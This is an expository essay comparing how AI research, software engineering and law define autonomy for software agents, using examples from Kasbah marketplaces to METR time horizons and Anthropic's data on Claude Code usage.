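# What autonomy means for software agents in law, AI and software engineering

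## Software agents, delegation and the word autonomy

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for a person, a firm or another program and chooses at least some of its own actions. AI researchers, software engineers and lawyers all describe such programs as autonomous, but the word means something different in each field, and some philosophers object to applying it to programs at all. The disagreement affects how far people think an agent may depart from its instructions, who is responsible when the result goes wrong, what makes the agent's decisions rational, and how to manage large numbers of agents whose interactions nobody planned.

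### Agents that shop and sell

Many of the early examples come from online shopping in the 1990s. In *Agent-mediated electronic commerce*, Guttman, Moukas and Maes (1998) described software agents as programs to which a person can delegate all or part of a task. They wrote that agents differ from traditional software because they are personalised, run continuously and are "semi-autonomous". Some of the programs they surveyed did very little. Andersen Consulting's BargainFinder requested a product's price from nine merchants' websites. A third of the online CD shops blocked its requests, partly because they did not want to compete on price alone. A later program, Jango, avoided this by sending requests from each shopper's own browser, so they looked like visits from ordinary customers.

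BargainFinder and Jango compared prices and left the rest to the shopper. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the MIT Media Lab in 1996, also automated the haggling. As Chavez and Maes explained in *Kasbah*, a seller created an agent and gave it a deadline, a desired price and a lowest acceptable price. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it along a curve that the user picked (linear, quadratic or cubic), reaching the minimum at the deadline. At each turn it offered the item at the current price to one potential buyer's agent. If that agent refused, the selling agent asked for its price and recorded the answer. The selling agent went first to buyers it had never contacted, then to whichever had last named the highest price. Buying agents worked the same way in reverse. Users could change the settings at any time and could require their agent to get approval before closing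 a deal. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a trial in which about 200 people used a slightly modified version over six hours.

In most of the agents that people now discuss, a large language model chooses the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such an agent's work as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A surrounding program called the harness runs the cycle and carries out the model's tool calls, such as a web search or a payment. The agent's "action space" is everything its tools and permissions let it do. A Kasbah agent could send a handful of fixed messages about prices and items, while a language-model agent with a browser and a payment card can do most of what a human customer can do online.

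In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a marketplace much like Kasbah, called *Project Deal*. Claude interviewed employees at the San Francisco office about what they might sell and buy. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. Over one week, the agents wrote the listings, negotiated and struck 186 deals for goods that included a snowboard and a plastic bag of ping-pong balls. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

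### Principals, agents and mandates

Each of these programs works for somebody, and delegation creates that relationship. AI researchers still use the definition that Falcone and Castelfranchi gave in 1999 in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. Party A delegates to party B when A needs or would like B to perform some action and includes that action in A's own plan. They write the delegated task as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. They pair the two because anyone who asks for an action also wants some result from it, and anyone who asks for a result is asking for at least one action, even without knowing which.

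This definition covers cases in which B does not know about the arrangement. A merchant that relies on other people's price-comparison agents to send it customers has delegated to them in what Falcone and Castelfranchi call the weak sense. Strict delegation, the kind that matters here, requires an agreement. B accepts the task and commits itself to A, and each side knows that the other knows this. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the two parties client and contractor, while lawyers call them principal and agent. The principal is the person, firm or program for whom the agent acts.

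The principal gives the agent a mandate, which consists of the task, the limits on how the agent may carry it out, and the permissions it needs. In Kasbah the mandate was a web form with an item, a date and some prices. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which appeared in 2025, makes the mandate a signed digital record. According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, the user delegates a payment task to a shopping agent, which builds a cart and obtains the user's authorisation. The specification also provides for a trusted screen that obtains the user's informed consent before creating the signed mandate, and the merchant must check that the agent has approval to buy those particular items. *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*, from Constellation Research, reports that in the 2025 version one mandate captured the user's initial request and a second covered the final purchase.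 Such a record can show what the principal allowed, but not whether the agent chose well among the allowed options.

An agent usually has several allowed options, and Falcone and Castelfranchi's explanation for this is persuasive. Principals may leave choices open to save effort or because they lack a skill, but often they do not know enough to settle them. The agent will meet prices, delays and stock levels that nobody could have listed beforehand, so part of the decision has to wait until then. An agent's latitude is the set of choices that its mandate leaves to it. Delegation is open when the principal states a result and leaves the means to the agent, and closed when the principal specifies the task completely.

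### Automation and autonomy

Autonomy comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Literally, an autonomous being gives itself laws, which is roughly what Kant and later philosophers mean when they call a person autonomous. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a short 2020 guide for people who work on technology regulation, notes that this is a high standard. Even human patients can fall short of it when illness or pressure from others undermines their decisions. Engineers use a lower standard, calling a system autonomous if it can perform some function without real-time interaction with a human operator, even though its designers and operators still set its goals.

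The engineers' definition is too broad, since even a washing machine meets it. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed a narrower one. It wrote that autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which then acts within specific boundaries. A system whose rules permit no deviation is automated, not autonomous, however long it runs unattended. An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and select among them, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A standing order that pays the rent on the first of each month is automated, while a program that watches several accounts and works out how and when to pay a set of bills may be autonomous. The Board conceded that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes preferred to speak of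 autonomous capabilities. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, still use the Board's definition as the starting point for comparing autonomy in law, ethics and AI.

Kasbah is a good test of where automation ends and autonomy begins. Chavez and Maes wrote that their agents were not "tremendously smart", but also that they were "completely autonomous". In one of their examples, an agent selling an ace of spades lowers its price at a constant rate from 100 to 50 over 226 seconds. Another agent wants any spade and raises its price at a constant rate from 70 to 110 over 286 seconds. The two prices meet after about 83 seconds, near 82, so anyone who knows the settings can work out in advance roughly when the agents will agree and at what price. The only uncertainty comes from the random order in which the marketplace gives agents their turns. This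 looks like automation by the Board's definition. Chavez and Maes used "autonomous" to mean that the agent negotiates without its user stepping in, which a program can do even if it has no real choice to make.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous only when it has no mandate in force, so that no principal retains authority over it. Where its goals came from makes no difference. If an owner can still revoke or override them, the agent is a delegated agent, and its ability to run for weeks without help is only "operational self-sufficiency". The Defense Science Board, by contrast, treats delegation as the source of autonomy, so a shopping agent that its owner can still override would be autonomous under the Board's definition but not under the 2026 one.

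### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Much of this conflict arises because writers call an agent autonomous without specifying from whom, on what matter, or in what context. Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, observed that researchers had no commonly agreed definition of autonomy, although most definitions of an agent relied on the notion. They proposed that an agent X is autonomous from another party Y (such as a user or a second agent) on a matter p in a context C if, in that context, Y does not impose what X does about p.

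On this definition, "the agent is autonomous" is incomplete until we specify the party Y, the matter p and the context C. Take the Kasbah selling agent in an ordinary negotiation, and let p be the order in which it approaches buyers. The agent is autonomous with respect to its user, who never specified an order, but not with respect to Chavez and Maes, who wrote the rule that determines it. If p is the asking price, the agent is not autonomous even with respect to the user, who set the end points and picked the curve. Chavez and Maes were therefore right that the agent is autonomous if Y is the user and p is the order of approach, while a critic who called it automated would be right for other choices of Y and p.

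The Board and the 2026 theory also conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of autonomy. The Board described an agent's latitude over a particular decision, within limits set by someone else. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* is about whether any principal keeps the authority to override the agent, whatever the matter. An agent can easily have latitude over a decision while a principal keeps that authority.

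Changing any one of the places can change the answer. The University of Queensland's guide illustrates p with an aircraft whose autopilot holds course and altitude. The aircraft has autonomy in flight, but none in refuelling or take-off. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of autonomy for a single agent, keeping its model, tools and request fixed and changing only the user's role. A full description of X, including its model, is therefore not enough to tell a buyer how autonomous the agent will be in use.

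The weak point of the definition is the word "impose". Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, thought the definition useful but complained that "imposed", "context" and p had no precise meaning. They suggested a replacement in terms of data. Agent B controls agent A in a given context if B can write to every source of data that A reads there. If no single agent can do this, A is relatively autonomous in that context. This can be checked, at least in principle, but the test is very easy to pass. A spreadsheet that pulls in exchange rates from a bank would be autonomous with respect to its user, who does not supply the rates. The test also equates influence over inputs with control over conduct. A looser reading works better for agents under a mandate. On this reading, Y imposes X's behaviour on a matter when Y leaves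 X only one course of action. This stays close to the Defense Science Board's remark about rules that permit no deviation. Some vagueness remains, for instance where every alternative is formally open but X can afford only one.

### The toner order

Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to keep the office supplied with printer toner this month and to spend no more than $2,000. The agent is built on a language model and deals with sellers' agents, which are also programs. The firm is the principal. The mandate consists of the task (keeping the office in toner), two limits (the month and the $2,000) and permission to place orders. The agent's latitude consists of the choices the firm has left open, which are the seller, the brand, the quantity and the day for ordering.

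Is the purchasing agent autonomous? The table fills in the three places in three ways.

| With respect to whom (Y) | On what matter (p) | In what context (C) | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Which seller to use, and when to order | Toner orders this month, within the $2,000 | Yes, because the firm left both open |
| The firm | The most it may spend | The same orders | No, because the firm fixed the ceiling |
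| A seller's agent | Whether to accept a quoted price | A negotiation between the two programs | Yes, as long as the seller's agent can only make offers |

Small changes to the story change these answers. If the firm had a contract with a single supplier, the agent would lose its autonomy over the choice of seller but might keep it over the day of the order. If a manager had to approve every order above $500, the first answer would hold only for smaller orders, even though the program would be the same.

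AI researchers, software engineers and lawyers focus on different parts of this example. AI researchers ask whether the agent can keep the printers supplied without anyone stepping in, using what it observes and learns about prices and consumption. Software engineers ask whether the agent's own code decides when to run its ordering routine, or whether a message from a seller's agent can trigger it. Lawyers ask whether the firm gave the agent authority to make this particular purchase and so must pay for it.

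## The view from AI: acting without intervention, with goals and learning of one's own

An AI researcher would probably ask whether the toner agent needs anyone to step in while it works, where its goals come from, and whether it can correct its initial assumptions. Since the 1990s, AI researchers have based a definition of autonomy on each of these questions, and an agent can easily meet one definition and fail the others. Many researchers now measure autonomy by degree instead of using these definitions.

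### Acting without intervention

In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties of an agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. The list appears in Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, which compares the definitions that agent researchers were using at the time. For Wooldridge and Jennings, an autonomous agent works without direct intervention from humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means communicating with other agents, and reactivity means responding in good time to changes in the environment. They class taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal as pro-activeness, separate from autonomy.

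Internal state is the information a program keeps from one step to the next, such as the toner agent's count of the cartridges in the cupboard. If the agent controls this state, a seller's program cannot overwrite the count directly. It can only send a message, and the agent's code determines what happens to the count. Software engineers have based a design approach, encapsulated control, on this half of the definition.

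Very simple programs can easily meet the other half, working without intervention. Franklin and Graesser's recurring example is a payroll program. They thought it would not be autonomous even if it started itself on a certain day each month and ran untouched, and they proposed a definition that would exclude it. In their view, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its payslips do not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for another call. A spell checker that a writer runs on a document typically fails too, though one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might pass.

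Franklin and Graesser allowed an agent's "own agenda" to consist of goals that a designer had built in. They tested the idea on an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George says, so it consults George and then obeys. They concluded that even this agent acts autonomously, since consulting and obeying both serve its own drive, though they placed it on the fuzzy boundary of the concept. They also accepted that a thermostat meets their definition.

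George's agent resembles the toner agent, which also exists to do what somebody tells it, so Franklin and Graesser's definition suits delegated agents well. But the definition then counts any goal inside the system as the system's "own", whoever put it there. Luc Steels, a robotics researcher, set a stricter standard in 1995, which Luck and d'Inverno describe in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*. He required an autonomous system to be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. He called most robots of the time automatic because they could not do this and were still under their designers' control.

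### Goals of one's own

Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose work with Falcone supplied the definition of delegation, made the origin of an agent's goals central to autonomy. His 1995 conditions appear in Omicini's lecture slides *On Autonomy*. An agent is goal-autonomous if it has its own goals. Full social autonomy is harder to achieve because it also depends on how the agent deals with others who want it to pursue their goals.

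A fully socially autonomous agent has goals that do not derive from anyone else's will, and it can decide between conflicting goals. It adopts another agent's goal only by choice, and only if it sees doing so as a way to achieve a goal it already has. Castelfranchi's autonomous agent is therefore self-interested. Others can try to influence its goals only by changing its beliefs, and it applies its own criteria before it believes anything. If a seller's agent announced that toner prices would double tomorrow, a fully autonomous buyer would decide whether to believe this before changing its plans.

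Omicini disagrees that an agent needs goals. He defines an autonomous agent as one that contains its own control and a criterion for governing it. The criterion can be a goal, but it can also be a set of rules for reacting to events.

### How motivations produce goals

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, worked out how a program might generate goals. They started by defining an agent unusually broadly, as anything that serves somebody's goal. A knife is an object with attributes (a sharp edge) and capabilities (it cuts). When someone cuts a steak with it, the knife becomes that person's agent. A cup on a desk becomes an agent when someone uses it as a paperweight.

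If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and colleagues end it with autonomous agents, which generate goals from motivations. A motivation is a standing preference that gives the agent reasons to adopt goals but doesn't itself specify a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Their framework describes each thing by its sets of attributes, capabilities, goals and motivations. A thing with capabilities but no goals is an object, one with goals but no motivations is an agent, and one with both goals and motivations is an autonomous agent.

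They write a motivation as a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is a real number giving its strength, and *b* is true if the strength is fixed and false if it varies. Their examples include curiosity, safety and hunger, but in a program these are only names for numbers. Hunger rises the longer the agent goes without food and falls when it eats.

To choose an action, the agent first updates the variable strengths according to its own condition and its surroundings. A motivation takes effect when its strength passes a threshold or, in another version, when it is the strongest. The agent then searches a repository of known goals and works out how each would affect its motivations. It picks the goal that helps most, excluding any that it already has or that conflict with its current goals. It may, however, drop current goals if that would help more. Then it acts,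 and success weakens the motivation that prompted the goal.

Suppose, for example, that a purchasing program has one motivation to avoid shortages, ⟨shortage, *v*, false⟩, and another to save money, ⟨thrift, 0.4, true⟩. Its repository contains two goals:

- Getting an express delivery would do a lot for the shortage (+1) but would be expensive (−0.6 for thrift).
- Finding a cheaper supplier would take a week, so it would do little for the shortage (+0.2) but a lot for thrift (+0.8).

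Luck and colleagues don't specify the arithmetic. A simple rule is to multiply each effect by the strength of the motivation and add the results. When the cupboard is full and *v* = 0.1, the express delivery scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.14 and the cheaper supplier scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.34, so the program looks for a supplier. When the cupboard is almost empty and *v* = 0.9, the scores are 0.66 and 0.50, so it orders the express delivery. The sellers, their prices and the repository are the same in both cases.

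Autonomy in this framework does not come in degrees, even though the strengths of motivations vary continuously. An agent can generate goals if and only if it has at least one motivation. Luck and colleagues mention that goal generation might come in degrees but set the idea aside.

Independence, by contrast, comes in degrees. In an example from Luck and colleagues, Michael needs a co-author, a laptop and a floppy disk to write a paper, so he is far from independent, but the goal is still his. Even deciding to follow an expert's orders for a while would be an exercise of his autonomy. Luck and colleagues also summarise 1999 work by Barber and Martin that does treat autonomy as a matter of degree, based on an agent's share in making a decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides by consensus has less as the group grows, and one that only takes orders has none.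 Luck and colleagues regard this as a measure of independence, but accept it as a practical approximation to autonomy, partly because engineers can adjust it.

Their definition doesn't clearly separate motivations from goals. One of the robot drives they cite as a precedent is "hunger", which means keeping the battery charged. But a charged battery is a state of the world, so by their test it should be a goal. A programmer could also make a thermostat count as autonomous by relabelling its parts. The gap between the desired and actual temperatures becomes a motivation called "cold", which generates the goal of a warm room when it is strong enough. Even in a more elaborate agent, the designer still chooses the motivations, so Steels could reasonably object that the designer is still in control, only less directly.

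Under this framework, autonomy is an odd thing to want in a tool, because by definition nobody can control an autonomous agent's goals from outside. A designer can, however, build in motivations that keep its behaviour within limits. Luck and colleagues warned that such agents could be very dangerous in charge of tanks or missiles. An autonomous agent also chooses whether to adopt other people's goals, so a user would have to persuade it to help.

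### Learning to correct what one was built with

In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig emphasize learning. They define an agent as autonomous if it can learn "to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge" (quoted in Sartor and Omicini, 2016, *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*). The more an agent can use its own experience to correct its designers' omissions and mistakes, without anyone reprogramming it or giving it new instructions, the more autonomous it is.

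By this definition, autonomy comes in degrees and doesn't depend on whose goals the agent pursues. A program that runs unattended for ten years on its factory settings has no autonomy, but one that uses its observations to correct its model of the world may have a lot, even if it checks in with its owner every hour.

### Testing the toner agent

On a generous reading, the toner agent passes Wooldridge and Jennings's test. It monitors the stock, gets quotes and places orders without anyone stepping in, and it keeps its own record of what is in the cupboard. If a manager has to approve orders above $500, it is autonomous only for smaller ones. It also passes Franklin and Graesser's test, because it runs all month and each order changes the stock it later observes.

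The toner agent fails Castelfranchi's test and that of Luck and colleagues, whose framework puts it in the same class as a knife used to cut steak. The agent may set itself the goal of getting three quotes by Wednesday, but that goal only serves the one the firm gave it. The firm can also rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, which breaks Castelfranchi's rule that nobody can change an autonomous agent's goals directly.

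One possible reply is that training may leave a language model with general tendencies, such as a tendency to be helpful, that look a bit like motivations. They describe no particular state of the world, but they lead the model to adopt particular goals. If they count as motivations, the toner agent would order toner because doing so is helpful, and Luck and colleagues would have to call it autonomous. The reply does not work against Castelfranchi, because the firm can still change the agent's goals by typing a new instruction.

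For Russell and Norvig, whether the agent is autonomous depends on what it does with evidence. Suppose the firm tells it that the office prints 14,000 pages a month and that a cartridge lasts for 2,000 pages, the manufacturer's figure. The office should then need seven cartridges a month. But this office prints a lot of charts, so a cartridge lasts for only 1,400 pages and the office needs ten. An agent that notices this and orders ten is autonomous in this respect, while one that goes on ordering seven is not, even if nobody ever intervenes. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people are using it, so the agent would probably have to write the corrected figure in its notes. If the harness deleted the notes each month, the agent would have to relearn the figure each time.

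### Levels of permission

Few of the agents that firms buy have goals of their own, so a definition of autonomy that requires such goals leaves little to measure. Engineers find independence more useful and have long graded it on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. A US military roadmap in Omicini's slides has four levels, and its "fully autonomous" systems receive their goals from humans, so Luck and colleagues would not call them autonomous.

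The scales do not translate easily into one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several of them, including one that starts with a system doing a single automated task, moves on to a range of tasks, and ends with a system that performs all tasks without oversight. Because this scale combines the range of tasks with the lack of oversight, a single-purpose program that runs unsupervised has no obvious place on it. Two of the collected scales also use the label "consultant" differently, one for the AI's role at level 2 and the other for the user's role at level 3.

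The scale on which the user can be a consultant comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The user may be a person or another agent. The table gives the paper's five levels, with the toner agent as an example.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | How the toner agent might work |
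|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | An employee does the ordering and asks the agent to compare two quotes |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The employee edits the agent's plan and phones one of the suppliers |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The agent asks which brands have jammed the printers, then plans the orders |
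| 4 | Approver | The agent decides, and the user removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | A manager approves orders above $500 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off | The firm finds out about orders from a log |

These levels describe how much an agent is permitted to do on its own. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a level separately from the agent's capability, since they can make even a very capable agent ask before every action. In practice, though, an agent may have more freedom than its level implies. If a busy manager approves every order without reading it, a level 4 agent works much like a level 5 one. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem.

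They also propose finding an agent's level by experiment. The evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent passes. Its level is the one that matches the least help it needed. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or environment.

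This test does not fit their definition very well. An agent might fail on its own because its developers made it wait for approval or because it is not good enough at the task. It gets a lower level in both cases, although only the wait for approval is a design decision. A bad agent that gives users no way to get involved should be at level 5 by definition, but it might never pass the test.

### Autonomy in use

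An agent that is permitted to act alone may not do so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to examine what people actually let agents do. Some came from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Others came from the interface through which outside developers use Claude, where it could see thousands of customers but only one tool call at a time.

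For Claude Code, the main measure was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic noted that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and inferred that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That is plausible, but turn length is a crude measure, because it falls when a faster model does the same work and rises when users are more ambitious. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February.

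People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step in advance. Some of the increase in running without approvals may also be because Claude Code requires them by default and people take time to change their settings.

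Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent may therefore still ask questions after a user has given it full permission.

In the sample of 998,481 tool calls from outside developers, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Claude also scored the calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and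 4.8 for risk. Because the same models can appear at both ends of the scale, Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, and one that depends on the model, the user and the product together.

### Task length as a measure of capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something else, namely how difficult a task an agent can complete without help. Its method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, starts with people. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. If a task takes a human *t* hours, the curve has the form

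P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h* the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. If β = 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

METR says that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can act autonomously. An agent with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for five hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent also does not have an even chance of success on every five-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

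METR's original measurements, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, up from a little over threefold at the original rate.

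The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its early 2026 set. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the normal differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

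The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

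METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update added some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for open delegation, where the principal relies on the agent to judge what counts as a good result.

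The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are estimates from another index of AI capability, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. Even so, a firm should not assume that an agent with a week-long horizon can take over a week of an employee's work.

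### Three dimensions instead of one scale

An agent's permission, use and capability can differ. A single number would not describe the toner agent well if it had permission to place any order within its budget, asked the manager about half of them, and ran on a model that could handle a far harder purchasing job.

Sartor and Omicini argued against single scales before any of these measurements existed. Their 2016 chapter divides autonomy into independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture. Independence is the ability to carry out a task without outside direction. Cognitive skills include the ability to gain new knowledge, and they place Russell and Norvig's definition here. Cognitive architecture concerns how a system's internal states affect its behavior, including whether it adapts and pursues goals. They call the dimensions orthogonal, meaning a system can have very different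 levels of autonomy on each.

An agent's independence and skill can differ widely. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background and does large numbers of sums without supervision, using a calculator as its only tool. It is highly independent but can do very little. A frontier model that has to ask permission before every action has a lot of skill but hardly any independence. An agent's architecture can also vary independently of its skill. A simple simulated creature with Luck and colleagues' hunger and safety motivations would generate its own goals, even if it could only find food and avoid walls.

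The dimensions are connected, because a system that adapts will usually gain skills over time, and people tend to give more independence to agents that have proved competent. But separating them shows a gap in the current measurements. Feng and colleagues' levels and Anthropic's usage figures are about independence, and METR's horizons are about skill. None measures whether an agent has goals of its own, which is what made it autonomous for Castelfranchi and for Luck and colleagues.

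## The view from software engineering: control kept inside the component

Software engineers can call a program autonomous based on its structure, in particular on whether a component controls when its own code runs. Such a component has encapsulated control, meaning that control is kept inside the component, out of reach of the rest of the program. The program does not need to have goals of its own or learn anything.

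### From whole programs to agents

James Odell presented encapsulated control as the last of four stages in the history of programming, first in *Objects and Agents* (ADTmag, 2001) and then in a journal version, *Objects and Agents Compared* (2002). He built on Parunak's *Go to the Ant* (1997), which had compared the same stages by who controls a unit's code, its state and when it runs.

Suppose a firm wrote its toner-ordering code in each of the four styles. In a monolithic program, the lines that order toner sit among the lines for payroll and invoices. The programmer manages all the data, and an operator starts the whole program at once. Modular programming divides the program into reusable subroutines. A subroutine called `reorder(stock, budget)` has its own code but keeps no data between calls, so the calling code must supply the stock and the budget each time.

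In object-oriented programming, a program is built from objects, each of which keeps its own data. A stockroom object would hold the count of cartridges, and other parts of the program could change that count only through the object's operations, called methods. The object is passive because its methods run only when something else calls them. An agent has its own thread of control, a sequence of instructions that keeps running whether or not other code calls it. It can check the stock every morning and decide whether to order more.

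| Stage | Unit | Who controls its behaviour? | Who controls its state? | Who controls its invocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Whole program | The programmer | The programmer | The operator |
| Modular | Subroutine | The subroutine | The caller, who supplies the values | The caller |
| Object-oriented | Object | The object | The object | The caller, who sends a message |
| Agent | Agent | The agent | The agent | The agent, through its rules or goals |

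"Control" in this table can only mean control while the program is running, because a programmer writes the code at every stage. Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiss draw a sharper contrast in *Agents and Computational Autonomy*, writing that older approaches produce systems whose behaviour is fully determined from outside, for instance by a programmer at design time. But a programmer also writes the rules of a simple agent, so its behaviour would also count as determined from outside.

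### Calls and requests

Odell described agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go". The difference is easiest to see in code. Here is a toner buyer as an object:

```
object TonerBuyer:
    method order(n):
        buy(n)

buyer.order(10)              // the caller decides: this buys 10
```

And here it is as an agent:

A toner-buying agent illustrates how a software component can keep control of its own actions. The agent runs continuously and requests quotes from sellers whenever fewer than three units are in stock, without waiting for an outside request ("go"). When a request to order toner arrives, the agent buys only if the quantity is no more than needed and the cost is within budget. Otherwise, it refuses the request ("no").

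send(buyer, "order 10")      // the receiver decides: this may buy nothing
```

In the first version, any program that can reach `order` can spend the firm's money, whereas in the second, other programs can only send a request. Odell pointed out in ADTmag that programmers normally treat it as an error if an object does not carry out a caller's request. A refusal from an agent, however, is an ordinary result that the sender must be designed to handle. FIPA, a standards body for agents, required every agent to be able to handle any message it received, and refusing counted as handling it.

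In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) explained why a component should be able to refuse a request, using the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The objects in a program usually have the same designers, who can make sure that one object calls another only when this serves the whole program. Agents that belong to different firms have no such common purpose, and an action that suits the agent requesting it may harm the agent asked to perform it.

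A programmer could put the same checks inside the object's `order` method. Jennings and colleagues conceded this, but replied that such checks are not part of the basic object-oriented model. An object with checks would still have to wait for a call, but a programmer can also give it its own thread. Jennings and colleagues agreed that these "active objects" come quite close to autonomous agents. Encapsulated control is therefore a way of arranging code, and most general-purpose languages allow it. An ordinary web server has it, because the server runs continuously and rejects requests from visitors who send too many.

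If web servers are autonomous, autonomy alone cannot make something an agent in any interesting sense. Jennings and colleagues accepted this. They said that thermostats and a Unix program that displays an icon when new email arrives were autonomous but were not agents. An agent also needed the other properties on Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 list, such as taking the initiative.

### Autonomy without goals

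Omicini took the opposite approach, making autonomy the only defining feature of an agent and deriving its other features from it. If an agent encapsulates its control, no other component can make it run. Only data, not control, crosses the agent's boundary. Other agents can therefore influence it only by giving it information, so agents have to communicate. Since nothing outside can start the agent, it has to be able to start itself, which makes it proactive.

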